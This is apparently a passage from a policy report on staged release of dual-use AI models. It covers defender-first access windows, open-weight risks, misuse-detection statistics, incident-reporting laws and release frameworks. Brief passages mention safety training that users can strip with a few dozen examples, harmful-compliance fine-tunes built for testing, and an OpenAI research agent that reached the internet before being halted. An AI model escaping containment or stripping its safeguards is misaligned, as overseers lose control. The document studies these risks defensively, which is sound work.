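The 168-day window is much less certain than the advantage of giving defenders access first. Landolt and colleagues had no data on the losses from delaying a release, so they chose a value, and a higher value shortens the window. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was 84 days. Five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from the AI models' test results. The analysis also assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which real defenders can't, and that the attacker has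 no access to a comparable AI model until the window ends.

### How liability affects the window

Defenders also need a reason to use their head start. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. The head start gives the bank time, and liability for harm from a break-in determines how hard the bank works during it.

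Increasing the bank's liability can make the outcome worse, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws will hurry to find one first. Suppose the bank spends another $3 million on searching. If the attacker did not speed up, expected losses would fall by $5 million. If the attacker hurries, they might fall by only $2 million, and the extra search would cost more than it saved. In that case, making the bank pay for only part of the harm works better than making it pay for all of it.

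A longer window changes this, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker gets the model. Gans finds that the best level of liability never falls as the window lengthens, and that full liability is best once the window is long enough. But if delaying public access does harm, a short window with partial liability may be better overall. Policymakers therefore need to choose the window's length and the level of liability together. A developer usually controls only the window, so it should find out how much the companies it gives early access would lose from a breach.

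The model covers one bank and one attacker, and its main results assume that the bank starts with little exposure to attack. It shows how the incentives interact but doesn't give a window length in days. Gans adds that AI that makes both sides better at finding flaws strengthens the case for staged access but doesn't necessarily require longer windows.

### Whom withholding delays

An early-access window gives defenders no head start over attackers who already have a substitute for the model. Commey does not assume that attackers wait for the public release. A sophisticated attacker might steal the model, copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, or download a foreign equivalent. Withholding the model therefore delays only people who can't do any of these things, including many defenders.

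In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. A year after the developer withholds the model, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, but only 50% of the defenders would. Withholding still holds back opportunists, who can rarely get a substitute. If opportunists would do a great deal of damage, withholding can be the better policy even though it hurts defenders more than sophisticated attackers.

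Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent control in 18% and open weights with few restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. With a wider range, permanent control came out best in 32% of combinations. None of the inputs was measured, and the model assumes each side obtains a substitute independently, although one leak could supply everyone at once.

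### Deploying before two deadlines

The most useful part of Commey's model for a release decision is a condition on the window. Defenders have to put their protection in place before the public release and before attackers get a substitute. If m is the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, s is the rate at which attackers obtain substitutes, and t is the length of the window in years, the probability of success is:

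m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first factor is the chance that deployment comes before the substitute if the window never closes. The second is the chance that deployment or the substitute, or both, come before the window closes. Suppose m is 4 a year, so that deployment takes three months on average, and s is 0.95 a year. For a 90-day window, the result is 0.81 × 0.70, or about 57%. For a 180-day window, it is 0.81 × 0.91, or about 74%.

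The shortest average deployment time in the main range of values that Commey tested is three months, and the main example uses 4.8 months. For the time to a substitute, the last two rows of the table use 5.5 months instead of the main example's value. This is the midpoint of a recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking.

| Average time to deploy | Average time to a substitute | 90-day window | 180-day window | No public release |
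|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 57% | 74% | 81% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 59% | 72% |
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| 4.8 months | 5.5 months | 37% | 48% | 53% |

Slow deployment limits the benefit of a 90-day window more than fast attackers do. If no attacker could get a substitute within those 90 days, the 57% in the first row would rise only to 63%. Deploying twice as fast would raise it to 80%, a larger gain than doubling the window would give. A developer may therefore achieve more by paying for patches and engineers than by postponing the public release.

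The percentages describe one typical deployment, so 57% is also the expected share of similar defenders who finish in time. They don't cover organisations outside the selected group. The formula also leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the defenders.

### What happened under Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a defender-first programme, on 7 April 2026. The company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 launch partners, including its own staff, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, had proposed a similar coalition in May 2025.

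The window had no fixed end. Anthropic said at the launch that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that it hoped to release models of this class once it had much stronger safeguards, which no company then had.

The best-known success was at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its staff found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, before any public release. That was more than ten times as many as they had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

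Progress was much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. In July, Garrity counted only 126 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, from 23,019 findings. This count understates the repairs, because a project's maintainers can fix a flaw without publishing an entry. Anthropic's own counts include such repairs when it learns of them. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

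| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched, as far as Anthropic knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

Patches rose more than sixfold in just over five months, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. CVE entries had reached 230 by November. Most of the possible flaws had not reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed that 94% of them were real.

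Mozilla could act quickly because its staff were repairing their own code. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Even so, Anthropic reports that serious flaws took only two weeks to patch on average, though this average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched.

These counts allow a rough check on the deployment rate in Commey's formula. Suppose, generously, that all 629 patches repaired flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Maintainers would then have patched 39% of those flaws by 2 November, 164 days later. A rate of 4 a year implies 83%, and 2.5 a year implies 67%. A figure of 39% corresponds to a rate of about 1.1 a year, which gives a 90-day window a 21% chance of success and a 180-day window 34%. The true rate could be higher, since Anthropic doesn't hear of every patch and some reports were mistaken or too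 minor to fix. It could also be lower, since users still have to install a patch after maintainers publish it.

Anthropic's records also have problems. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared them about five months into the project. The main dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger showed 202. Of the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some of the unpatched flaws may therefore be less serious than the totals suggest.

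### Whether the head start reduced attacks

The large companies in the programme did better than the open-source projects. Mosk compared 13 of these companies with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic bars from using its models. Access was associated with a 120% rise in published flaws, or about 36 more a month for each company. Flaws credited to the companies' own staff rose from about four a month to 32. The companies took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported, so the extra work didn't visibly slow them down.

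Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, so they are an imperfect comparison. The estimated rise was only about 40% when measured against 26 large companies outside China, but that comparison had to end in May because some of those companies may have gained access afterward.

There is no clear evidence yet that attacks fell. The share of published flaws that attackers exploited went down, but mainly because the companies published many more flaws. The number exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month across the group. Mosk notes that this rules out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. A benefit could still appear later, since attackers had probably developed, before the programme began, most of the exploits they used that summer. The data don't show when users installed the patches.

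Glasswing protected some people more than others. Chinese companies make many of the world's home routers and cameras, which criminals take over to use in other attacks. An American household with a Chinese router therefore gained less from Glasswing than one with an iPhone. Some of the benefit still spread through independent researchers, who sell the flaws they find. Those who had worked only on the participating companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in software from other non-Chinese companies.

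No open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in the first ten weeks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, scored 21.4 on a US government test of exploit writing, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2. But if open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one could have caught up between August and November, when most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch.

### What a developer loses with open weights

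Even if a developer would detect misuse of a hosted model before it caused serious harm, the same may not be true if the model is released with open weights. The developer has to estimate time to detection again, counting only what banks, websites, victims and other outsiders would notice. In the earlier example of an influence operation, serious harm would have begun after almost 27 weeks, but the provider stopped the operation after 20. If the operator had used open weights and social networks had taken 35 weeks to stop the operation, serious harm would have begun before they stopped it.

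The developer of an open-weight model also loses most of its ability to respond after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a developer can stop further downloads or encourage users to switch to a safer version, but it can't withdraw the copies people already have. Safety training offers little lasting protection, because users can undo current methods in minutes with a few dozen examples.

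Hardware requirements slow some users down. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for its open-weight model Kimi K3. But renting a model can be very cheap. Commey cites the institute's estimate that a long simulated cyberattack cost $1.19 at DeepSeek V4-Pro's advertised price and about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of openness, with each wider tier requiring stronger evidence of safety. For misuse, the evidence would have to show that losing the ability to recall the model is tolerable. It might be tolerable if the worst plausible damage is small or reversible, if outsiders can stop the misuse without the provider's help, or if the release adds little to what people can already do with substitutes. The developer can't justify the release by promising to correct it later, because it would no longer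 be able to.

### Using the lag behind the frontier

Withholding a model doesn't keep its abilities scarce for long. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once one company has reached it. A government trying to keep that ability from terrorists would have to monitor more and more people as the computers needed became less powerful. Such control would become intrusive and ineffective.

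Toner prefers to treat the lag between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". During that time, society knows what misusers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For example, banks and power companies could improve their security, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment. Toner supports modest delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer, and recommends better forecasts so that preparation can start earlier.

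The latest estimate of the lag, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, is four to seven months for hacking. The institute compared models by release date, and it regards its evidence on long attacks as weaker than its evidence on short tasks. The lag may be longer for criminals who need time to put an open model to use, or shorter for those who can steal a closed one.

Four to seven months is enough for a company to patch most of its important systems, since the median time to patch a known exploited flaw is 87 days. It is too short for many other defences. The American rules on DNA orders take full effect about 11 months after publication, and developing a new vaccine or improving indoor air can take years. If open-weight models trail by a similar time in biology, preparation has to start well before a dangerous model exists. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short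 if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a way to make existing public models much more capable.

### A staged path to open weights

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how a developer could use that time. The American company proposes widening access in stages:

- vetted defenders use the hosted model to find weaknesses and patch systems;
- vetted defenders fine-tune it to build tools that detect or block attacks;
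- vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings;
- the public uses it under monitoring, which reveals how people try to misuse it;
- anyone can download the weights.

A model can skip stages or stop before the last one. At each decision, the company would choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports. Monitored public use is especially valuable because it is the last stage at which the company can observe misuse and still withdraw the model. But the company has not yet said what evidence would justify each step or what would stop a release, so nobody can check a decision against the plan.

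The monitored stage can also be too short to help defenders. Commey records that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, 11 days after hosted access began. Even if only defenders had had access during those 11 days, and they needed three months on average to deploy their protection, they would have had about an 11% chance of finishing in time, according to the formula for a defender-first window.

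Thinking Machines has released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge, harmful requests, and misuse involving images and sound in 17 languages. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, so it could see what people might do with the models after removing the safeguards. Even these versions did no better on weapons and hacking tasks than open-weight models that people could already download.

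The last test matters most for open weights, because it doesn't rely on refusals that users can remove. Its result supports releasing a model that is no more dangerous than those already available, but gives little guidance for a more capable one. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Research by the UK AI Security Institute with EleutherAI and Oxford University found that models trained this way could resist harmful fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training.

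A filtered model can still be more dangerous than the one before it. Suppose that removing cyberattack material lowers a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and that its predecessor scored 30%. The new model fails twice as many tasks as it would have without the filtering, but it still scores 50 points higher than its predecessor, compared with 60 points higher if unfiltered.

Hacking ability may be hard to remove from a model because it draws on general programming skill. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find flaws, according to Mosk. The ability came from better reasoning about code and from working more independently. Thinking Machines suggests that biology may be different, since much of the dangerous knowledge consists of laboratory methods and results that a model learns from particular documents. It calls this an open question, because a capable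 model might work out what its developer removed.

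## How long each stage of a release must last

A stage of a release can end without confirmed misuse because nobody misused the model, or because nobody has noticed the misuse yet. If the stage is much shorter than the time to detection, the absence of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody misused the model. A developer that widens access after every month without a confirmed case may be learning very little from waiting.

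### What a quiet month rules out

Suppose a stage lasts 30 days, new cases of misuse start at a steady rate throughout it, and someone eventually detects every case. By the end, the earliest cases have had almost 30 days to come to light and the latest only a few hours. If time to detection is exponential, the share of cases detected by the end is:

V = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

Here T is the length of the stage and λ is the daily detection rate, which equals 0.693 divided by the median time to detection. With a median of 14 days, Mandiant's dwell time for all intrusions, λT is 1.49 and V is 48%. With a median of 122 days, its dwell time for espionage, λT is 0.17 and V is 8%. These medians are stand-ins because providers don't publish their own figures, and they count time from the break-in.

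Cases may occur during a stage even if the developer detects none. If cases occur independently and the developer would detect an average of *a* cases per stage, the chance of detecting none is e^(−*a*), which falls to 5% when *a* is about 3. Detecting none therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, an average of more than about 3 ÷ V cases per stage, where V is the share of cases the developer detects before the stage ends. That limit is about 6 cases if the median is 14 days and 37 if it is 122 days.

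A longer stage helps in two ways, because more cases start during it and a larger share of them come to light.

| Stage length | Share detected (median 14 days) | Cases per 30 days not ruled out | Share detected (median 122 days) | Cases per 30 days not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 48% | 6.3 | 8% | 37 |
| 60 days | 68% | 2.2 | 15% | 9.8 |
| 90 days | 78% | 1.3 | 22% | 4.6 |
| 180 days | 89% | 0.6 | 37% | 1.3 |

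A developer can also work backwards from the amount of misuse it would tolerate. If it could accept five cases a month, it would need a quiet stage of about 35 days with the shorter median and 87 days with the longer one. Five undetected cases a month might not matter for spam, but no practical stage length would rule out enough attempts to grow a pathogen, so in that case the developer has to rely on blocking and vetting.

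The formula optimistically assumes that every case eventually comes to light. If 40% never do, however long the stage lasts, the 30-day limits rise from 6 to 10 and from 37 to 62. The formula is also too optimistic if misuse grows during the stage, because more of the cases will then be recent and less likely to have been detected.

### Who is using the model

Rare misuse may not occur in a small stage. If one user in 100,000 would misuse the model seriously, a stage with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a user. To have a 95% chance of detecting at least one, the developer would need about 300,000 users if detection were immediate, or about 625,000 if only 48% of cases came to light by the end of the stage.

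Early users, such as staff and vetted partners, also differ from later ones because the developer knows who they are and they could lose their jobs for misusing the model. If no misuse is detected among them, that is poor evidence of how anonymous members of the public will behave, however long the stage lasts. The developer can still use the stage to check whether partners in a defender-first window are repairing their software.

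A stage also tests only the kind of access it offers. Thinking Machines points out that letting customers fine-tune a hosted model allows a higher level of misuse than letting them only ask it questions. Three months of ordinary chat without incident would therefore not justify opening fine-tuning to everyone.

Some misusers may wait until the monitored stage ends. Someone with one serious plan has little reason to risk it while use is monitored if the developer has promised to publish the weights on a set date. Leaving the date open makes waiting less attractive, but it also makes it harder for defenders to plan.

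These limits all seem to favour long stages, but Thinking Machines argues that stages must be short enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to seven months at hacking, so by the end of a 180-day stage misusers may already have a substitute. Any further delay would inconvenience honest users for little gain in safety.

### What to decide before the stage begins

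Once a launch date is near, people under commercial pressure can find reasons to treat an ambiguous result as a good one. It is harder to do this if they have written down what each result would mean. For a hosted model that is good at finding software flaws, the plan might look like this:

| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as a case? | An account that used the model in a real attack, confirmed by an investigator |
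| Who looks? | Two investigators every day, with a named contact at each partner |
| What widens access? | At least 90 days with no more than two cases, and detection of 80% of the attempts staged by testers |
| What narrows access? | One attack on a hospital, or an alarm from a weekly count |
| Who can stop the model, and how fast? | The person on duty, alone, within five minutes at any hour |

The developer should record each case under the date of first misuse, not the date of detection. During the second stage, the developer will keep discovering cases from the first, and these may show that widening access was a mistake. If the second stage was the publication of the weights, the developer cannot undo it.

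Stopping a release should require approval from fewer people than restarting it. If a stop is mistaken, honest users lose some hours of work, but an attack may finish while staff try to reach a committee. The person on duty also needs to be allowed to make mistakes, since someone who expects blame for every false alarm will wait for more evidence.

### Choosing between false alarms and delay

For common kinds of misuse, a single case doesn't justify narrowing access, so the developer has to distinguish a real rise in misuse from random variation. Waiting for a large rise before acting reduces false alarms but lets harm continue for longer. Statisticians call this problem sequential detection because the evidence arrives gradually.

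One simple method is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Each week the developer updates a running score:

new score = old score + confirmed cases − allowance

Each week, the developer adds the number of new cases to a running score and subtracts a fixed allowance. The score resets to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm if it reaches a threshold. Suppose one case a week is normal and three a week would be a reason to narrow access, so the developer sets the allowance at two. In four weeks with 1, 3, 2 and 4 cases, the score would be 0, 1, 1 and 3. A threshold of three would raise an alarm in the fourth week, even though no single week except perhaps the last looks alarming by itself.

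The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The figures below assume that weekly cases vary at random around their average.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to notice a rise to three cases a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| 2 | 43 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 3 | 152 weeks | 3.4 weeks |

Raising the threshold from one to three makes false alarms about 12 times rarer and only doubles the delay. In a four-week stage, the chance of a false alarm falls from 28% to about 2%. But a delay of 3.4 weeks takes up most of the stage, so a rise that began halfway through would often go unnoticed until after the decision to widen access.

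The delay in the table starts when confirmed cases rise, which happens after misuse rises. If investigators take a median of two weeks to detect a case, the alarm comes about two weeks later than the table suggests. The allowance also has to grow with the number of users, or the rule will raise an alarm merely because more people are using the model.

A sensible first response to an alarm is a reversible step that causes little disruption, such as admitting no new users while investigators check the alarm. For severe misuse, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon, one confirmed case should be enough to restrict access immediately, without relying on a running score.

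### How developers handle this now

OpenAI requires a safety review each time it widens access to a model. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal safety advisory group may check the decision and that a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Before staff can use a model outside its sealed environment, OpenAI must test how it behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of real programming work. Before public release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

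Reviewing earlier alerts is a good use of a stage because it provides evidence from one group of users for the next decision. But how staff use a model is still a poor guide to deliberate misuse by strangers, which OpenAI treats as a new danger at public release.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's system for halting research models within 35 seconds of an order, which also stops their output if the system itself fails. The halt works even if researchers haven't written a stop function into their own programs. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and engineers are trying to cut it to zero, according to 日本時事新聞.

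The system covers research, including training and evaluation, so its speed doesn't show how fast OpenAI could withdraw a public model or close the accounts of someone misusing it. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the research agent that reached the internet in September 2026. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

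Actual stage lengths vary widely. OpenAI left about three months between versions of GPT-2, and Anthropic set no end date for Project Glasswing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 after 11 days of hosted access. By the formula above, an 11-day stage reveals 23% of cases if the median time to detection is 14 days, and 3% if it is 122 days. That would be too little evidence for almost any decision that relies on seeing no misuse, especially an irreversible one.

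Some companies now wait for a condition instead of a date. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner likewise argues that slowing AI development should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay.

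Ending a stage when a condition is met suits the purpose better than ending it on a fixed date, because a model doesn't become safe just because 90 days have passed. But outsiders can check a date more easily, and a developer can meet a condition such as "no misuse so far" by ending the stage before misuse would have been detected. The two work best together, with a minimum length based on time to detection and a standard that the model must also meet before access widens.

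### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists five principles for a federal law. One is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which would require a company to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait applies to this use of the model, not to its public release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) gives the recommended wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which Amodei called an experiment and may extend.

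Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only the model's use in AI development inside the company. It does not set how long vetted users should have a model before the public does. The wait is meant to keep each model from immediately speeding up work on its successor, and it could do so even if nobody observed anything during that time. A release stage, however, has to produce evidence about misuse. If a developer used a 14-day stage for that purpose, it would see 28% of cases with the shorter median and 4% with the longer one.

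### Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to report serious incidents to a government, though the RAISE Act is not due to take effect until January 2027. The EU's voluntary code of practice commits developers who sign it to do the same, and signing helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the Californian and European rules in one process, which covers its public models and some risks from its internal ones.

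| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

Reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or, under the EU code, of its model's involvement. They therefore limit part of the response time but not the time to detection, so a developer that takes six months to notice an incident can still report it on time.

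All the ordinary reporting deadlines are too slow for fast harms. The mass attack on PaperCut servers lasted about 31 hours, so a report after two days would have come too late for every victim GreyNoise recorded. A fraudster can empty a bank account in minutes. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, infections double during New York's 72-hour deadline and grow 32-fold during California's 15-day deadline. California's 24-hour rule would be far more useful in that case.

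The longer deadlines suit slow harms better. For an espionage campaign that would run for 122 days, a 15-day delay takes about an eighth of the time, and an authority could still protect secrets not yet stolen. A biological attack that takes months to prepare would also leave time to respond. However, the rules mostly concern harm that has already happened, so a developer that discovers someone's preparations may have no duty under them to report it.

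Much everyday misuse, such as a fake sexual image or a stolen deposit, falls outside SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. A developer therefore needs its own, much shorter deadlines for warning the people who can stop a particular harm, such as the bank holding a payment or the maker of the software under attack.

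## Whether relative speed should decide a release

Comparing time to detection with time to harm leaves out whether the damage would have happened anyway and what honest users lose while they wait for the release. Other tests start with these questions, and some lead to a different decision about the same model.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Most AI companies' safety policies contain them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Their main advantage is that developers can test a model against them before release. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, argues that estimates of how likely and how severe harm would be are still too unreliable to decide a release, and that developers can evaluate a model's abilities more reliably.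 The same objection applies to relative speed, because it is hard to estimate how long it would take to detect a kind of misuse that nobody has tried yet.

Three current frameworks rely on thresholds: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Google's framework applies to Google DeepMind's models, and OpenAI (2026) calls its own framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

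| Company | Example of a threshold | Condition for release | Where speed comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Safeguards at least as strong as the existing ones, plus a recommended "strong argument" that misuse won't make catastrophe much more likely | "Quickly detecting and acting on" misuse can support the argument |
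| Google | The model helps enough with major cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Acceptable remaining risk, supported by a safety case | Harm from manipulation develops more slowly, which counts against costly protection from theft |
| OpenAI | The model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No time limit |

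None of the three compares the time needed to detect and stop misuse with the time to harm. Anthropic gives no figure for "quickly". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the "strong argument" is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow unconditionally. Google mentions the slower pace of manipulation only when discussing how well to protect a model from theft, and still recommends the same security level for manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

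OpenAI focuses on risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*. The last criterion relates to speed, because people have to stop irreversible harm before it happens. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, objects that the sections on safeguards don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

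The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came much closer to a speed test. For models that needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix any way around them "promptly enough" to keep attackers from getting meaningful help towards causing a catastrophe. This is the rule D + R < H, with the delays counted from when someone first gets around the safeguards. The current version doesn't contain this condition. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid and prefers an overall argument that a model is safe.

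Thresholds and relative speed lead to different decisions about Grok's photo editing. The three frameworks don't track any ability needed to undress someone in a photograph, so a developer following them alone could have released the feature without a filter. Under the speed comparison, the developer would have needed a filter, because the harm took seconds. Supporters of thresholds can reply that the frameworks are meant only for the worst harms, and Anthropic does leave other kinds to its usage policy. A developer can also use both tests, with thresholds to identify which models need safeguards and relative speed to help decide whether monitoring is enough or it has to block requests.

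### Marginal risk

If people can already cause a harm with another model, withholding a new one won't prevent it. According to Commey's summary, Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that developers should measure the risk of an open model against its substitutes. Suppose people would use a new open image model to make 1,000 nonconsensual sexual images a month, but would have made 950 of them anyway with an existing app. Relative speed counts against the release, because all 1,000 images do harm before anyone can detect them. The marginal risk is only the extra 50 images a month. Thinking Machines used this kind of reasoning when it released Inkling.

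Google accepts the marginal-risk argument when other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If Anthropic relies on the argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it has to explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's chief executive, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the risk report.

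Such conditions are useful because small additions to risk accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, the total rise is 63%, although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. A substitute may also cover only part of an attack. Commey notes that a model can replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion.

A release can also change risk by changing how well misuse is monitored. An open-weight model adds risk even if it is no more capable than a hosted one, because misusers who switch to it escape the provider's review and take longer to detect. A new hosted model could reduce risk if it drew misusers away from open-weight models, because its provider could see what they were doing. A developer should therefore estimate the risk a release adds, then compare time to detection with time to harm for that added risk.

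### Severity first

When misuse could kill many people, even a small chance of late detection may be too high. Anderljung and Hazell favour restricting a capability when the possible harm is great and later measures work poorly. Their example is nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep others from obtaining because they are so hard to defend against.

Relative speed can favour a release that this argument would rule out. In the earlier example of a biological attack, a provider with a 10% chance of noticing the preparations each week had a 94% chance of noticing them within 26 weeks, so detection would usually come in time. But if a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage, the 6% chance of missing the preparations still leaves more than $6 billion of expected damage for each attempt that would otherwise succeed.

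A developer can account for severity in the speed comparison by tolerating fewer late detections. If an attack would cause $100 billion of damage, a developer willing to accept $1 million of expected damage per attempt could let one attempt in 100,000 go undetected until too late. But it could hardly confirm that its monitoring was this good, because testers would have to stage about 300,000 attempts without a miss to be 95% confident. For harms this severe, a developer needs a barrier that stops the misuse before it starts, with monitoring as a second defence.

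Barriers can also fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's biological filters did on contractors' conversations. Time to detection therefore matters even to a developer that puts severity first, because it has to find out quickly when a barrier stops working.

Applied strictly, severity first would also rule out useful research tools. In 2021, two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program so that it favoured toxic molecules, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000. Anderljung and Hazell suggest hosting such programs, blocking the most toxic results and letting researchers who need those results apply for approval. The two researchers had built their program from public data and software, so the marginal risk of releasing another might be small, but Anderljung and Hazell still think it worthwhile to reduce the number of people who could cause harm this way.

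### Deterrence

Slow detection can still prevent misuse if people expect to be caught and punished. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the law often punishes failed attempts.

Suppose a vetted engineer could use a model to steal $100,000 in an hour, but would lose $1 million in fines and future earnings if the police identified them. A 10% chance of identification would cancel the expected gain, even if the investigation took months. The speed comparison would count against giving the engineer access, because the theft would be over long before anyone detected it. Deterrence would support giving access, as long as the provider had checked the engineer's identity and kept records.

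This reasoning fails for people who have little to lose or whom the police can't reach:

- an anonymous user, who risks only an account;
- a thief using someone else's key, who expects investigators to find the wrong person;
- someone working for a hostile government, which will protect them;
- an attacker who is willing to die.

These include some of the people a developer has most reason to worry about. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases in 2026 of biological research that could have aided weapons development, some of them linked to Iran. Anthropic banned accounts, but a ban is a weak punishment for someone who can open another account or switch to an open-weight model. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse says the company also shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate. That may lead to arrests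 at home, but arrests are unlikely when the misuser's government supports the work.

Deterrence is also weak for open weights, because the developer keeps no record of what people do with them. Researchers have shown that each copy of an image model can have its own fingerprint, which lets investigators trace an image to the person who received that copy. This could deter vetted recipients, but not the public if everyone downloads the same file.

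Deterrence requires misusers to believe they will be caught, but telling them how would help them avoid it. Anderljung and Hazell compare this to speed cameras, which are much less effective when drivers know where they are. A provider can announce that it monitors use and works with the police without publishing its methods. It is hard to tell how well this deters misuse, because providers' reports describe the misusers they caught, not the people who were deterred.

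### The costs of delay

The rule D + R < H leaves out what honest users lose during a delay. Suppose that over three months, a model's honest uses would be worth $1 billion and its misuse would do $200 million of harm. A three-month delay would prevent that harm but lose the $1 billion. A filter that stopped 60% of the misuse and 10% of the honest use would prevent $120 million of harm and lose $100 million of value. Anderljung and Hazell recommend weighing restrictions this way, by how much they reduce misuse compared with honest use. In this example, the developer should release the model with the filter, even if all the remaining misuse did its harm before detection.

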